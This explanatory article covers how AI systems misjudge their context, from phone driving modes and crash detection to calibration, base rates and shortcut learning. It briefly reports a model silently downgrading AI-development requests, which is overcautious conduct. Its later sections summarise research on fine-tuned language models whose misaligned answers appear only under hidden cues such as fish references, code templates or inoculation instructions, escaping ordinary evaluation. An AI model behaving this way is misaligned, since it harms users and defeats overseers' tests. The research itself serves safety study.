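# Context misidentification in AI systems and the wrong behaviour it triggers

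## What does it mean for an AI system to misidentify its context?

An iPhone can silence messages when its motion suggests that its owner is driving. A passenger's phone moves in much the same way, so it may silence messages too.

An AI system misidentifies its context when it acts on a false belief about the facts of its situation that determine which behaviour is appropriate. This can happen in any system that has to infer those facts from indirect evidence and behaves differently depending on what it infers, including driverless cars, chat services and language-model agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks with software tools). In 2023, a Cruise driverless car treated a collision with a pedestrian as a side impact and pulled over, which is sensible after a minor side impact. A chat service that predicts its users' ages can similarly take an adult for a teenager. Such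 errors are hard to recognise from the behaviour alone because it would often have been right in some other situation.

### The four parts of the problem

The phone's driving mode, which Apple calls Driving Focus, shows the parts in a simple form.

- The true context is whether the owner is driving. The phone has no sensor that measures this fact directly.
- The cues are the signals that the phone can observe. Apple's *Use Driving Focus on your iPhone to concentrate on the road* lists detected motion and a Bluetooth connection to a car among the possible triggers.
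- The estimate is the probability that the system assigns to each possible context in the light of the cues.
- The rule maps the estimate to behaviour. A simple rule silences messages once the probability of driving passes a fixed threshold.

Computer scientists have used the word "context" more broadly. *Understanding and Using Context* (Dey, 2001) defines it as any information that characterises the situation of a person, place or object relevant to the interaction between a user and an application. In Dey's example of an indoor tour guide on a mobile device, the presence of companions is context because the sites they visit may interest the user, but the weather is not because the tour is indoors. The same test of relevance applies to the narrower meaning. Whether a phone should silence messages depends on which seat its owner occupies, not on the colour of the car. But defining context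 as information blurs the distinction between a fact and the evidence for it. The passenger's phone has accurate information about motion and still reaches a false conclusion about who is driving.

The mathematical version of the scheme comes from research on planning under uncertainty. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot that finds its way around an office building with unreliable sensors. A corridor sometimes looks like a corner, and the robot sometimes stays where it is when it tries to move. The robot's true position is a hidden state, and its sensor readings are observations. A component called the state estimator combines each new observation with the last action and the previous estimate, and a policy then selects an action. This model is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or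 POMDP. The technical sense of "belief" comes from this model and means a list of probabilities, one for each state the world might be in, without implying a mental life.

The estimator keeps the whole list of possible states and their probabilities because knowing only the most probable state is often not enough to choose an action. Suppose the robot's sensors indicate that it is in the northeast corner of a floor, but the fourth and seventh floors are almost equally probable. The robot should look for a sign on the wall. If it were almost certainly on the fourth floor, it should simply proceed. The fourth floor may be the most probable in both cases, but the best action also depends on how probable the other floors are.

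The earlier paper *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman) illustrates the same point with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a large reward. Listening carries a small penalty and locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time. After one sound from the left, the best policy is to listen again before opening either door. A rule for choosing actions can therefore include an action meant to improve the estimate.

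The same paper identified a limit on policies that choose an action from the latest observation alone. If two states of the world look identical but require different actions, such a policy can perform arbitrarily badly. Driving a car and riding in it as a passenger are two such states if motion is the only cue. Better processing of the motion data may not distinguish them, but a new cue can. For example, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, a passenger who receives the driving notification can tap "I'm Not Driving".

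### Explicit and implicit switching

A switch is a change from one pattern of behaviour to another. In explicit switching, a separate component selects a named mode, usually a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories). Driving Focus and several parts of modern chat services work this way. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router's cues include the type and complexity of the conversation and phrases such as "think hard about this".

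Safety systems also switch explicitly. According to an Anthropic support page, when a safety classifier flags a message to Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, the conversation can switch to a different model. If the user has turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or send it to a less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns developers that automated detection may misclassify legitimate security work and reroute the request to GPT-5.2. In all these designs, an engineer can record the classifier's output and the mode it selected, then work out which step went wrong.

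Implicit switching leaves no such record, because a single trained network responds differently to different inputs and no component signals a change of mode. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case, in which the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on a small set of recipes. One fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The researchers then asked the model pairs of questions that were unrelated to recipes and differed only in a reference to fish or the sea. When a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, none of the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to the user's interests. When the trip was a fishing trip, 8.7% were. A question about making a quick buck gave 0%, and the same question about the maritime industry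 gave 4.3%.

This pattern is called conditional misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when the input resembles particular training data. The altered model scored as well as the original on a standard truthfulness test with no marine references, so an ordinary evaluation would have missed the problem.

More than nine in ten answers to the fishing-trip question were still acceptable, so the cue made bad behaviour more likely but did not switch the model from one fixed mode to another. The experiment measured answers, so it does not show whether the network forms anything like an estimate of its context. For implicit switching, "estimate" and "threshold" therefore describe a system's behaviour from the outside. Engineers have no stored number to read or setting to adjust, but they can find the switch by changing the input and comparing the outputs, as the experiment did with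 matched questions.

### Kinds of error

A false switch is a change of behaviour that the context did not call for. Apple's crash detection feature, introduced in 2022, has produced many of them. It calls emergency services when a phone registers a jolt like that of a severe car crash. The University of Cincinnati (2022), relaying a report by the broadcaster WCPO, said that one Ohio emergency centre received 12 calls between September 18 and October 9 from iPhones whose owners were riding a roller coaster. Skiers also set off the feature that winter. A Minnesota sheriff quoted in Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* counted 155 false calls to one dispatch centre since the start of December. In Colorado, The Colorado Sun reported 15 to 20 automated calls a day from the four ski areas of Pitkin County, and dispatchers complained that the feature drew resources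 away from people who needed them.

MacRumors (2023) reported that Apple had acknowledged the false calls and adjusted crash detection, though it was unclear whether the changes had reduced calls from skiers. Apple also said the feature had already helped save several lives, which is the reason to tolerate some false calls.

A missed switch is a failure to change behaviour when the context requires it. If a car slid slowly into a ditch and injured its driver, the phone might not call for help because it detected no violent jolt. Missed switches can go unnoticed because the system carries on as before, while false switches tend to attract complaints.

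A late switch has the same effect as a missed one until it happens. If Driving Focus came on ten minutes into a journey, the phone would not silence messages for those ten minutes. A system can also be late returning to normal behaviour, as when a phone keeps silencing messages long after its owner has parked.

The remaining kind is repeated switching back and forth. Gizmodo described a man whose Driving Focus turned on and off all day while he sat at a desk at work. The phone was not moving, and the cause was unclear. Because a Focus applies by default to all of a user's compatible Apple devices, the alerts also appeared on the computer he was working on. Each activation was a false switch, and the constant changes were also a nuisance.

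### What context misidentification is not

A system can identify its context correctly and still behave badly if the rule it follows is at fault. In June 2026, AI researchers objected to a safeguard in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the model would silently downgrade some requests related to advanced AI development, so a researcher building an AI system would get a less capable model. Some critics said this would slow AI development. That objection holds even if the safeguard identifies every such request correctly.

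The switching mechanism can also break. Soon after GPT-5 appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its "autoswitcher" had been out of action for part of a day and that the model had seemed "way dumber" as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). A user who gets a weak answer to a hard question cannot tell whether the router mistook the question for an easy one or was not running. The two faults need different remedies, and for misrouted questions Altman also announced an adjustment to the decision boundary, the line at which the router chooses one model over the other.

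An attacker can also cause a false estimate by deliberately supplying a misleading cue. For example, a person who wants dangerous information might tell a chat service that the request comes from a hospital. In the cases above, the cues were unintentionally misleading, as when a skier's fall resembled a car crash. The difference matters for measurement because an engineer can estimate how often such cues mislead a system by sampling ordinary use, whereas an attacker searches for an unusual input that works and then repeats it.

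Mode confusion, in which a person misunderstands what mode a machine is in, is a long-established problem in aviation. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, described a mode error as taking an action that suits one mode of a device while the device is in another. They argued that pilots of highly automated aircraft need mode awareness, the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does, because such aircraft can change modes without a direct command.

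Their main example is the 1990 crash at Bangalore. The pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, which in that phase of flight activated a mode called OPEN DESCENT. The engines went to idle, and the automation held the selected speed by descending steeply. The crew discovered the change 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover. On this account, the automation had correctly detected how close the aircraft was to its target, but the pilot apparently hadn't noticed and so had no reason to expect a new mode.

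Sarter and Woods also tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator. During an aborted takeoff, 65% were unaware that the automatic throttle was controlling thrust, and only four managed the automation entirely correctly. A later textbook chapter, *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, treats mode error as a joint breakdown of human and machine. It requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a device that gives the same input different meanings in different modes.

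Both problems can occur in the same system. If a chat service misjudges a request and switches models without notice, the user sees a worse answer and can't tell why. Axios reported that OpenAI planned to show more clearly which model was responding after the GPT-5 launch, and Fortune reported that complaints about Fable 5 led Anthropic to improve its transparency. Such notices give the user a chance to correct a misjudgment, though they don't make the system's judgments more accurate.

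### Terms for measuring a classifier

Many classifiers give each input a score and use a threshold to turn that score into a decision. In crash detection, a positive is a decision that a crash has happened, and a false positive is that decision when there was no crash.

The false-positive rate is the share of cases without a crash in which the classifier reports one. The 155 calls in Minnesota are not enough to calculate this rate, because it also depends on how many falls the phones correctly ignored. People often confuse it with the share of emergency calls that turn out to be false. False-positive rates can also affect what users pay. Anthropic bills for requests that its classifiers block before any output only in the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest.

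Sensitivity is the share of real crashes that the classifier detects. A feature that called for help after every jolt would have perfect sensitivity but an unacceptably high false-positive rate, so neither figure is very informative without the other.

The base rate of a context is how often it occurs, regardless of the cues. The posterior is the probability of the context given the cues the system has seen, and it depends on both the cues and the base rate. For example, after the same jolt, a car crash is much more likely on a motorway than on a roller coaster, where car crashes do not happen.

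Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated system assigns a 70% probability of a crash to each of many events, about 70% of them turn out to be crashes. Calibration does not guarantee that a classifier is useful. A detector that gave every jolt the same probability, equal to the base rate of crashes, would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish a crash from a fall on a ski slope.

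## Why does an accurate classifier still switch at the wrong time?

Many wrong switches are not caused by a poor classifier. The cues may fit two contexts equally well. When a context is rare, even a very accurate detector can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Switching may also be justified when the context is probably absent, because missing it would do much more harm than switching by mistake.

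### Errors that no classifier can avoid

A classifier that relies only on motion cannot tell drivers from passengers, because both move identically. Suppose that when a phone detects the motion of a car, its owner is driving 70% of the time and riding as a passenger the other 30%. The most accurate rule is to assume that the owner is always driving, which is wrong 30% of the time. More training data would not reduce this error rate, because it is already the lowest that any classifier can achieve with the same cues, which statisticians call the Bayes error.

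A new cue can lower the Bayes error. Suppose that 80% of drivers' phones connect to the car by Bluetooth, but only 20% of passengers' phones do. Out of 100 journeys, 56 involve a connected driver, 14 an unconnected driver, 6 a connected passenger and 24 an unconnected passenger. The best rule is now to assume driving when the phone is connected and riding when it isn't. This rule is wrong for the 14 unconnected drivers and the 6 connected passengers, so the Bayes error is 20%.

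*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) explains that, for two contexts, the Bayes error equals the average of the smaller posterior probability. In the example, a connected phone has a 10% probability of belonging to a passenger, and an unconnected phone has a 37% probability of belonging to a driver. Averaging these figures, weighted by how often each case occurs, gives 20% again.

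Outside invented examples, engineers can seldom calculate the Bayes error exactly because, according to *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025), they rarely know the full probability distribution of the cues in each context. They can estimate it from samples instead. The estimate is useful because a classifier that has already reached this limit will not improve without different cues.

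### Rare contexts and false alarms

An overall error rate is a poor guide to how often an alarm is correct. Suppose a context occurs once in 1,000 cases, and a detector has 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. In 100,000 cases, the detector would on average raise 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

| | Context present | Context absent | Total |
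|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of 1,098 alarms are correct, a posterior of about 9%, so a system that switches at every alarm will be wrong in about ten of every eleven switches. Yet the detector is right in 99% of all cases. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.9%, so accuracy is a poor measure for rare contexts. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the same warning about classifiers that always predict the common outcome.

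The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, *s* for the sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate, is:

posterior = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is small, the false-positive rate affects the posterior far more than the sensitivity does. In the example, perfect sensitivity would raise the posterior only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%.

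The calculation is shorter using odds. Before the alarm, the odds that the context is present are 1 to 999. An alarm is 99 times as likely when the context is present as when it is absent, so the odds after the alarm are 99 to 999, or roughly 1 to 10.

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies the formula to detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of the images in a stream were synthetic, 57% of the alerts from one existing detector would be correct. For an ensemble of several detectors, the figure would be only 13%, because its false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high. The paper advises users to derive thresholds from their own base rates.

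### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Whether a system should switch on a 9% probability depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let *p* be the posterior, C_F the cost of a false switch and C_M the cost of a missed one. Switching has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_F, because it is a mistake only if the context is absent. Staying put has an expected cost of *p* × C_M. Switching is therefore cheaper when *p* × C_M is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_F, which rearranges to:

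*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) states the threshold in this form. If missed and false switches are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed switch is twenty times as bad as a false one, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the system should act on the 9% alarm even though the alarm is usually wrong.

Suppose a false switch does one unit of harm and a missed real case does 20. Acting on all 1,098 alarms then does 999 units of harm, because 999 of them are false. Ignoring them does 1,980, because 99 real cases are missed. As the table above shows, acting does about half as much harm, even though most of the switches are false.

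A false switch is not necessarily a bad decision. To judge it fairly, an investigator needs to know how likely the switch was to be correct given the evidence at the time, and the consequences of the alternatives. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment. The refusal can be rational even if the payment is most likely legitimate.

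Elkan's example also assigns costs and benefits to correct decisions. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. In such cases, C_F is the difference in payoff between switching and not switching when the context is absent, and C_M is the difference when it is present. For a $100 payment, C_F is $22 and C_M is $120, so the bank should refuse if the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%. For a $1,000 payment, the threshold falls to about 4%.

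The same rule can justify ignoring an alarm. If the context occurred once in 10,000 cases instead of once in 1,000, the context's posterior probability after an alarm would be about 1%, below the 4.8% threshold. The system should then keep its current behaviour, unless it can wait for more evidence.

### When the base rate changes

Developers often train a classifier on data in which a rare context is much more common than in use. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a deliberate practice in medicine. Suppose the context made up half of the training data for the detector above. After an alarm, the probability that the context was present would be 99% in that data but only 9% in use. A system that relied on the training figure would act as if the context were almost certainly present, when the alarm was probably false.

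Elkan proved a formula that corrects such probabilities. In odds form, it divides the posterior odds by the old base-rate odds and multiplies the result by the new ones. Here the odds of 99 to 1 become 99 to 999, which gives 9% again. The correction requires the new base rate and assumes that the cues within each context have not changed. For crash detection, this would mean that crashes and falls produce the same sensor readings as before and differ only in relative frequency.

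*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) tested a change of this kind. In its example, a bank routes customers' messages automatically but sends a message to a person if the model's confidence is below 90%. The bank chose that threshold when one message in ten was a complaint. After a service outage, four in ten are complaints.

The researchers resampled five public datasets so that only the frequency of each category changed, then measured the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped answers by stated confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An error of 0.10 means an average gap of ten percentage points.

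Moderate changes in frequency had modest effects. The tests compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options, with a specially trained classifier. Jev's calibration error grew significantly more than the classifier's on only one of the five datasets, by 1.7 percentage points. Its calibration error before any change was much larger on two datasets, at 9.5 and 27.9 percentage points. But the result does not rule out serious errors under a far greater change, such as when a context goes from half of the training data to one case in 1,000.

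Real changes also tend to affect more than the base rate. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked language models for the probability that an answer was correct, on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and summarising. In the main experiment, with eight models, they fitted corrections to the probabilities on one task and applied them to another. Adding a base-rate correction left the probabilities worse than the uncorrected ones in 49% of 448 transfers, although it had helped in simulations where only the base rate changed.

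Temperature scaling did better. It uses a single number to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. When fitted on the old task, it made the probabilities worse in 13% of transfers. With 16 labelled answers from the new task, that figure fell to 9%. These percentages are rough because each task had only 40 questions, but they suggest that a small sample from the new conditions can help more than an elaborate correction based on the old ones.

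### Calibration under changed conditions

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined how degraded inputs affect calibration. They used 16 image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output to label satellite and aerial images from four datasets. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

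On clean images, the classifiers were right about 84% of the time, with an average calibration error below 0.04. At the middle level of cloud, accuracy fell to 34%, and the calibration error exceeded 0.2 for 15 of the 16 encoders. At the highest level, accuracy was 15% and calibration errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Sensor noise did more damage than cloud, and blur did less. Almost all the classifiers became overconfident, meaning their confidence scores were higher than their accuracy.

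Some of the lost accuracy was probably unavoidable. The heaviest cloud covered the entire image, so the Bayes error likely rose too. A well-calibrated classifier would still have made many mistakes on these images, but with low confidence.

Calibration on clean images did not predict calibration under cloud. At the middle level of cloud, the rank correlation between the two was 0.07, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images did not solve the problem. A more complex classifier roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

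*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in classifiers that detect toxic comments. These classifiers use a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text. If a developer updates the model but not the classifier, the embeddings the classifier receives may change. The researchers imitated such updates by adding small distortions to the embeddings. Accuracy fell to about 52% on a test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, but average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%. At the largest distortion, answers given with 90% confidence were right 56% of the time.

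The classifier's confidence depends on how far an embedding lies from the boundary between toxic and harmless text. A distortion can move an embedding to the wrong side of that boundary but leave it just as far away, so the classifier gives the wrong answer with the same confidence. The researchers caution that real updates may alter embeddings in other ways.

Measuring how unfamiliar an input is and reducing the stated confidence accordingly can help. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a classifier that used camera images to predict whether a small robot car would stay on an indoor track. The method made the probabilities less extreme when the images looked unlike the training images, and it averaged predictions over slightly altered copies of each image. In tests with darkness, blur, disturbed steering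 or processing delays, it reduced the average calibration error from 0.274 to 0.116, about the same as the method's error in normal driving. Ordinary temperature scaling reduced it to 0.218.

Other studies are more encouraging about recent models. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks and tested them under real changes, such as a different medical scanner or location. Classifiers that started from foundation models, large networks already trained on broad data, were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. The results may differ partly because Lehmann and colleagues left their pretrained encoders unchanged, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues trained theirs further for each task.

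*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent vision models remained fairly well calibrated under severe changes, and that one of them, ConvNeXt, was underconfident. An underconfident system may switch too late or not at all because it understates the probability of a context.

Language models vary widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared the probabilities that leading models stated for their answers to multiple-choice questions. Two models did better than the human tester, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. A model's average calibration error can also hide the errors that matter most. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators and found that Llama-3.1-8B had a calibration error of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones. The model flagged too many harmless items, so a service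 that relied on its confidence would make many false switches.

For a system with one fixed threshold, calibration matters most near that threshold. If the threshold is 5%, reporting 90% instead of 60% makes no difference because the system switches either way, but reporting 3% instead of 8% stops it from switching when it should. Flores and colleagues add that if the base rate is uncertain, the probabilities need to be reliable over a wider range.

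Better average calibration can even lead to worse decisions. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a correction that improved the probabilities overall pushed many of them below a fixed threshold of 50%. The system then accepted 37% of answers instead of 74%, and the average cost of its decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

### Costs that nobody has stated

Every threshold implies how bad one outcome is relative to another, even if nobody chose that ratio. According to Elkan, standard learning algorithms implicitly use a threshold of 50%, which treats false and missed switches as equally bad. A threshold of 90% treats a false switch as nine times as bad as a missed one. The bank that sends messages to a person below 90% confidence acts as if a wrongly routed message costs ten times as much as a human check. That may be reasonable, but the bank can't tell without estimating both costs.

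The two kinds of error may also harm different people. If a phone fails to report a car crash, the injured driver suffers, whereas false calls burden dispatchers and other callers. The harm from each false call can also vary. One may take up a few minutes of a dispatcher's time, but on a day with many of them, another could delay the response to a real emergency. A formula with a fixed C_F does not account for this variation.

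Engineers can choose a threshold without calibrated probabilities by testing many thresholds on past cases and keeping the one whose errors do the least total harm. They still have to assign a number to the harm from each kind of error, and the context needs to be about as common in the past cases as it will be in use.

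## How do learned systems come to rely on the wrong cues?

A well-chosen threshold does not help a system that responds to the wrong cue. Engineers decide what information a network receives, but the network learns how to use it from examples, and training reinforces any cue that predicts the right answer in those examples. A system can therefore come to rely on a misleading cue without anyone choosing it.

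### How training selects a cue

Suppose a developer trains a network to recognise cows. The network labels a batch of pictures, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the errors. Responding to the shape of a cow reduces errors, but if nearly all the cows in the pictures stand on grass, so does responding to grass. The algorithm uses only the errors, which don't indicate which cue the developer intended. The difference becomes visible only when a picture contains one cue without the other, such as a cow on a beach.

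Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use cows and grass as an example of a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in training but not in use. They also trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons, which were smaller, were always in the other two corners. So a rule based on shape, size or location would have sorted every picture correctly.

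The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes, its answers were no better than guesses because it had learned the shapes' locations. Developers usually test a network on examples set aside at random from the same collection as the training data. Such a test could not have exposed the problem, because the shortcut works on those examples too. Nor would a larger collection with the same regularities have exposed it.

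Sometimes a shortcut predicts the training answers better than the intended cue does. Doctors often draw on the skin around a growth they suspect is cancerous, and a network trained on photographs of such growths can learn to look for the ink. If the ink matches the diagnosis in 95% of the training pictures, and the best rule based on the skin alone is right in 90%, a network that uses the ink makes half as many errors in training. But the ink is missing in a clinic that runs the network before a doctor has marked anything.

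*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this conflict from underspecification, in which the same training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary tests. The researchers trained several copies of a model, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The copies had similar test scores but behaved differently in stress tests designed to separate one cue from another. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. A developer who retrains a model on the same data may therefore get one that relies on different cues, and won't be able to tell from its ordinary test score.

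The same problem affects systems that learn to act. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, hardly more than the 55.50% achieved by a program that cycled through three rightward moves.

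Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, so the data did not determine which cue the agent would follow. The researchers expect networks to favour whichever cue is easier to learn.

A few training examples in which the cues conflict can change what an agent learns. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. But a maze agent that had learned to look for cheese in the top right corner kept relying on location until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area. How much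 variation an agent needs seems to depend on the task.

### Bad behaviour attached to a cue

The networks in these examples used a shortcut to choose an answer or a direction, but fine-tuning can also tie a much broader change in behaviour to an incidental cue. Earlier research had found that a language model trained on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, may also give harmful advice or endorse extreme views on unrelated subjects. This is called emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common remedies remove it or only restrict it to certain contexts.

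In their recipe experiment, only fish dishes contained poison. GPT-4o could have learned to be more harmful in general, which would conflict with the harmless recipes, or to be harmful only around fish, which fitted all the data. Its answers matched the second pattern, as they were misaligned only when a question mentioned fish or the sea.

The 8.7% rate for the fishing-trip question was the highest of three that the researchers selected from eight pairs of questions. The lowest was 1.4%, for a question about historical guests at a seafood dinner party. Misalignment increased with the share of poisonous recipes, which ranged from 10% to 30%. A second model, GPT-4.1, also misbehaved on some ordinary questions, even at the 10% share, so its misbehaviour was not limited to prompts with the fish cue.

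The effect was larger with insecure code. The researchers mixed examples of it with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for. In half the tests, they also instructed the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python text string.

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, no template | GPT-4o, template | GPT-4.1, no template | GPT-4.1, template |
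|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Without the template, a model trained mostly on insecure code looked almost as safe as one trained mostly on helpful conversations. With the template, even the model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to more than a fifth of the questions. Among other coding cues, a web application template had a strong effect, and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer had a more moderate one.

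The averages don't show how widely results varied between questions. For some questions, misalignment was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code. The researchers trained six copies of the model at several of the shares and found that chance did not explain the pattern. So the rate for one question at one share is a poor guide to the rate for other questions or shares.

### Why benign training can hide the behaviour

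Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples shifts a model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies that depend on features of the examples, such as a code template. Training on helpful conversations counteracts the general shift, because bad behaviour would produce errors on them. But these conversations contain no code templates, so they do little to correct the model's behaviour when one is present. When the two kinds of data are mixed, the insecure code examples also keep reinforcing bad behaviour in coding contexts. The model can then fit both sets of examples by behaving well in conversation and badly around code.

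The order of training matters. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when the template was present. This was about ten times the rate without the template, though most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. Mixed training led to a much higher rate, 22.3%, so the later training on helpful conversations must have removed much of the behaviour as well as hiding some of it.

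If this explanation is right, good examples should help most when they come from the context in which the model misbehaves. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, found evidence for this using training data that contained no bad behaviour. They fine-tuned four small open models on 1,000 examples of sound advice about keeping and sharing data, such as advice for researchers who wanted others to check their results. They then asked the models about situations in which the same advice would violate someone's privacy, such as how to handle the data of a mobile app's users. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4% before training to 11.9–31.2% afterwards.

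Adding as many as 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce these rates, but adding 50 examples of good answers about privacy brought them back to roughly where they had started. A developer would have difficulty knowing which 50 examples to add, because the training data gives little sign of where the advice will be harmful. General tests would not help much either, since the misbehaviour hardly appeared outside the matching subject.

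Bakman and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations to see how the advice had spread. Questions about research data and app data had similar representations even before training, and training shifted both in similar directions. When they made the representations less alike during training, misbehaviour fell in most of their tests, which suggests that the similarity was part of the cause. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it, so the models were not responding only to particular words.

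The researchers created most of their examples with another language model, but they found a weaker version of the effect in Dolly, a widely used training collection. They picked out 391 harmless questions about choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these questions were more likely to discriminate when asked which group of job applicants to avoid. Training on 391 random questions from Dolly had a smaller effect.

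### Why prompts with the opposite meaning can trigger it

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, deliberately ties bad behaviour to an instruction. During training, developers add a sentence that asks for or excuses the behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They leave the sentence out when people use the model, hoping the behaviour will disappear with it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that the behaviour was still fairly easy to bring back. Even the instruction "You write secure code" could make a model trained on insecure code give misaligned answers.

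Dubiński and colleagues found similar triggers after training GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with about 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format. When the researchers asked the model for its name in that format, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. They then trained ten copies with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When asked without that instruction, seven of the ten gave that name in at most 1% of answers.

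With the instruction restored, the nine copies in which it had suppressed the persona gave the name almost every time. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced it in 90% of answers from some copies and in none from others, although the copies differed only in their random seeds.

An instruction and its negation have opposite meanings but share most of their words. The training data had no examples that paired the negated instruction with normal behaviour, so nothing in it taught the model to treat the two differently. A rule that responds to any mention of unexpected characters fits that data as well as one that takes account of the word "never".

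*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) supports this account. The researchers used an invented word to mark a context in which bad behaviour was allowed, then fine-tuned the model on risky advice. The model often still gave misaligned answers when they negated the instruction or replaced the word with English synonyms, though the strength of the effect varied widely between copies of the model.

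Similar wording is probably only part of the explanation. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the internal state they produced in a model just before it answered. Prompts that produced a state close to the one in training were more likely to bring the trained behaviour back, and similarity of internal state predicted its return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The experiments covered two behaviours in one model family, Qwen2.5, and the correlation does not prove that the internal state causes the behaviour.

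Triggers are therefore hard to guess from the text of a prompt. They also depend on the choice of inoculation instruction. When Dubiński and colleagues inoculated against the Hitler persona with a sentence about a well-known 20th-century person, only prompts very close to that sentence brought the persona back.

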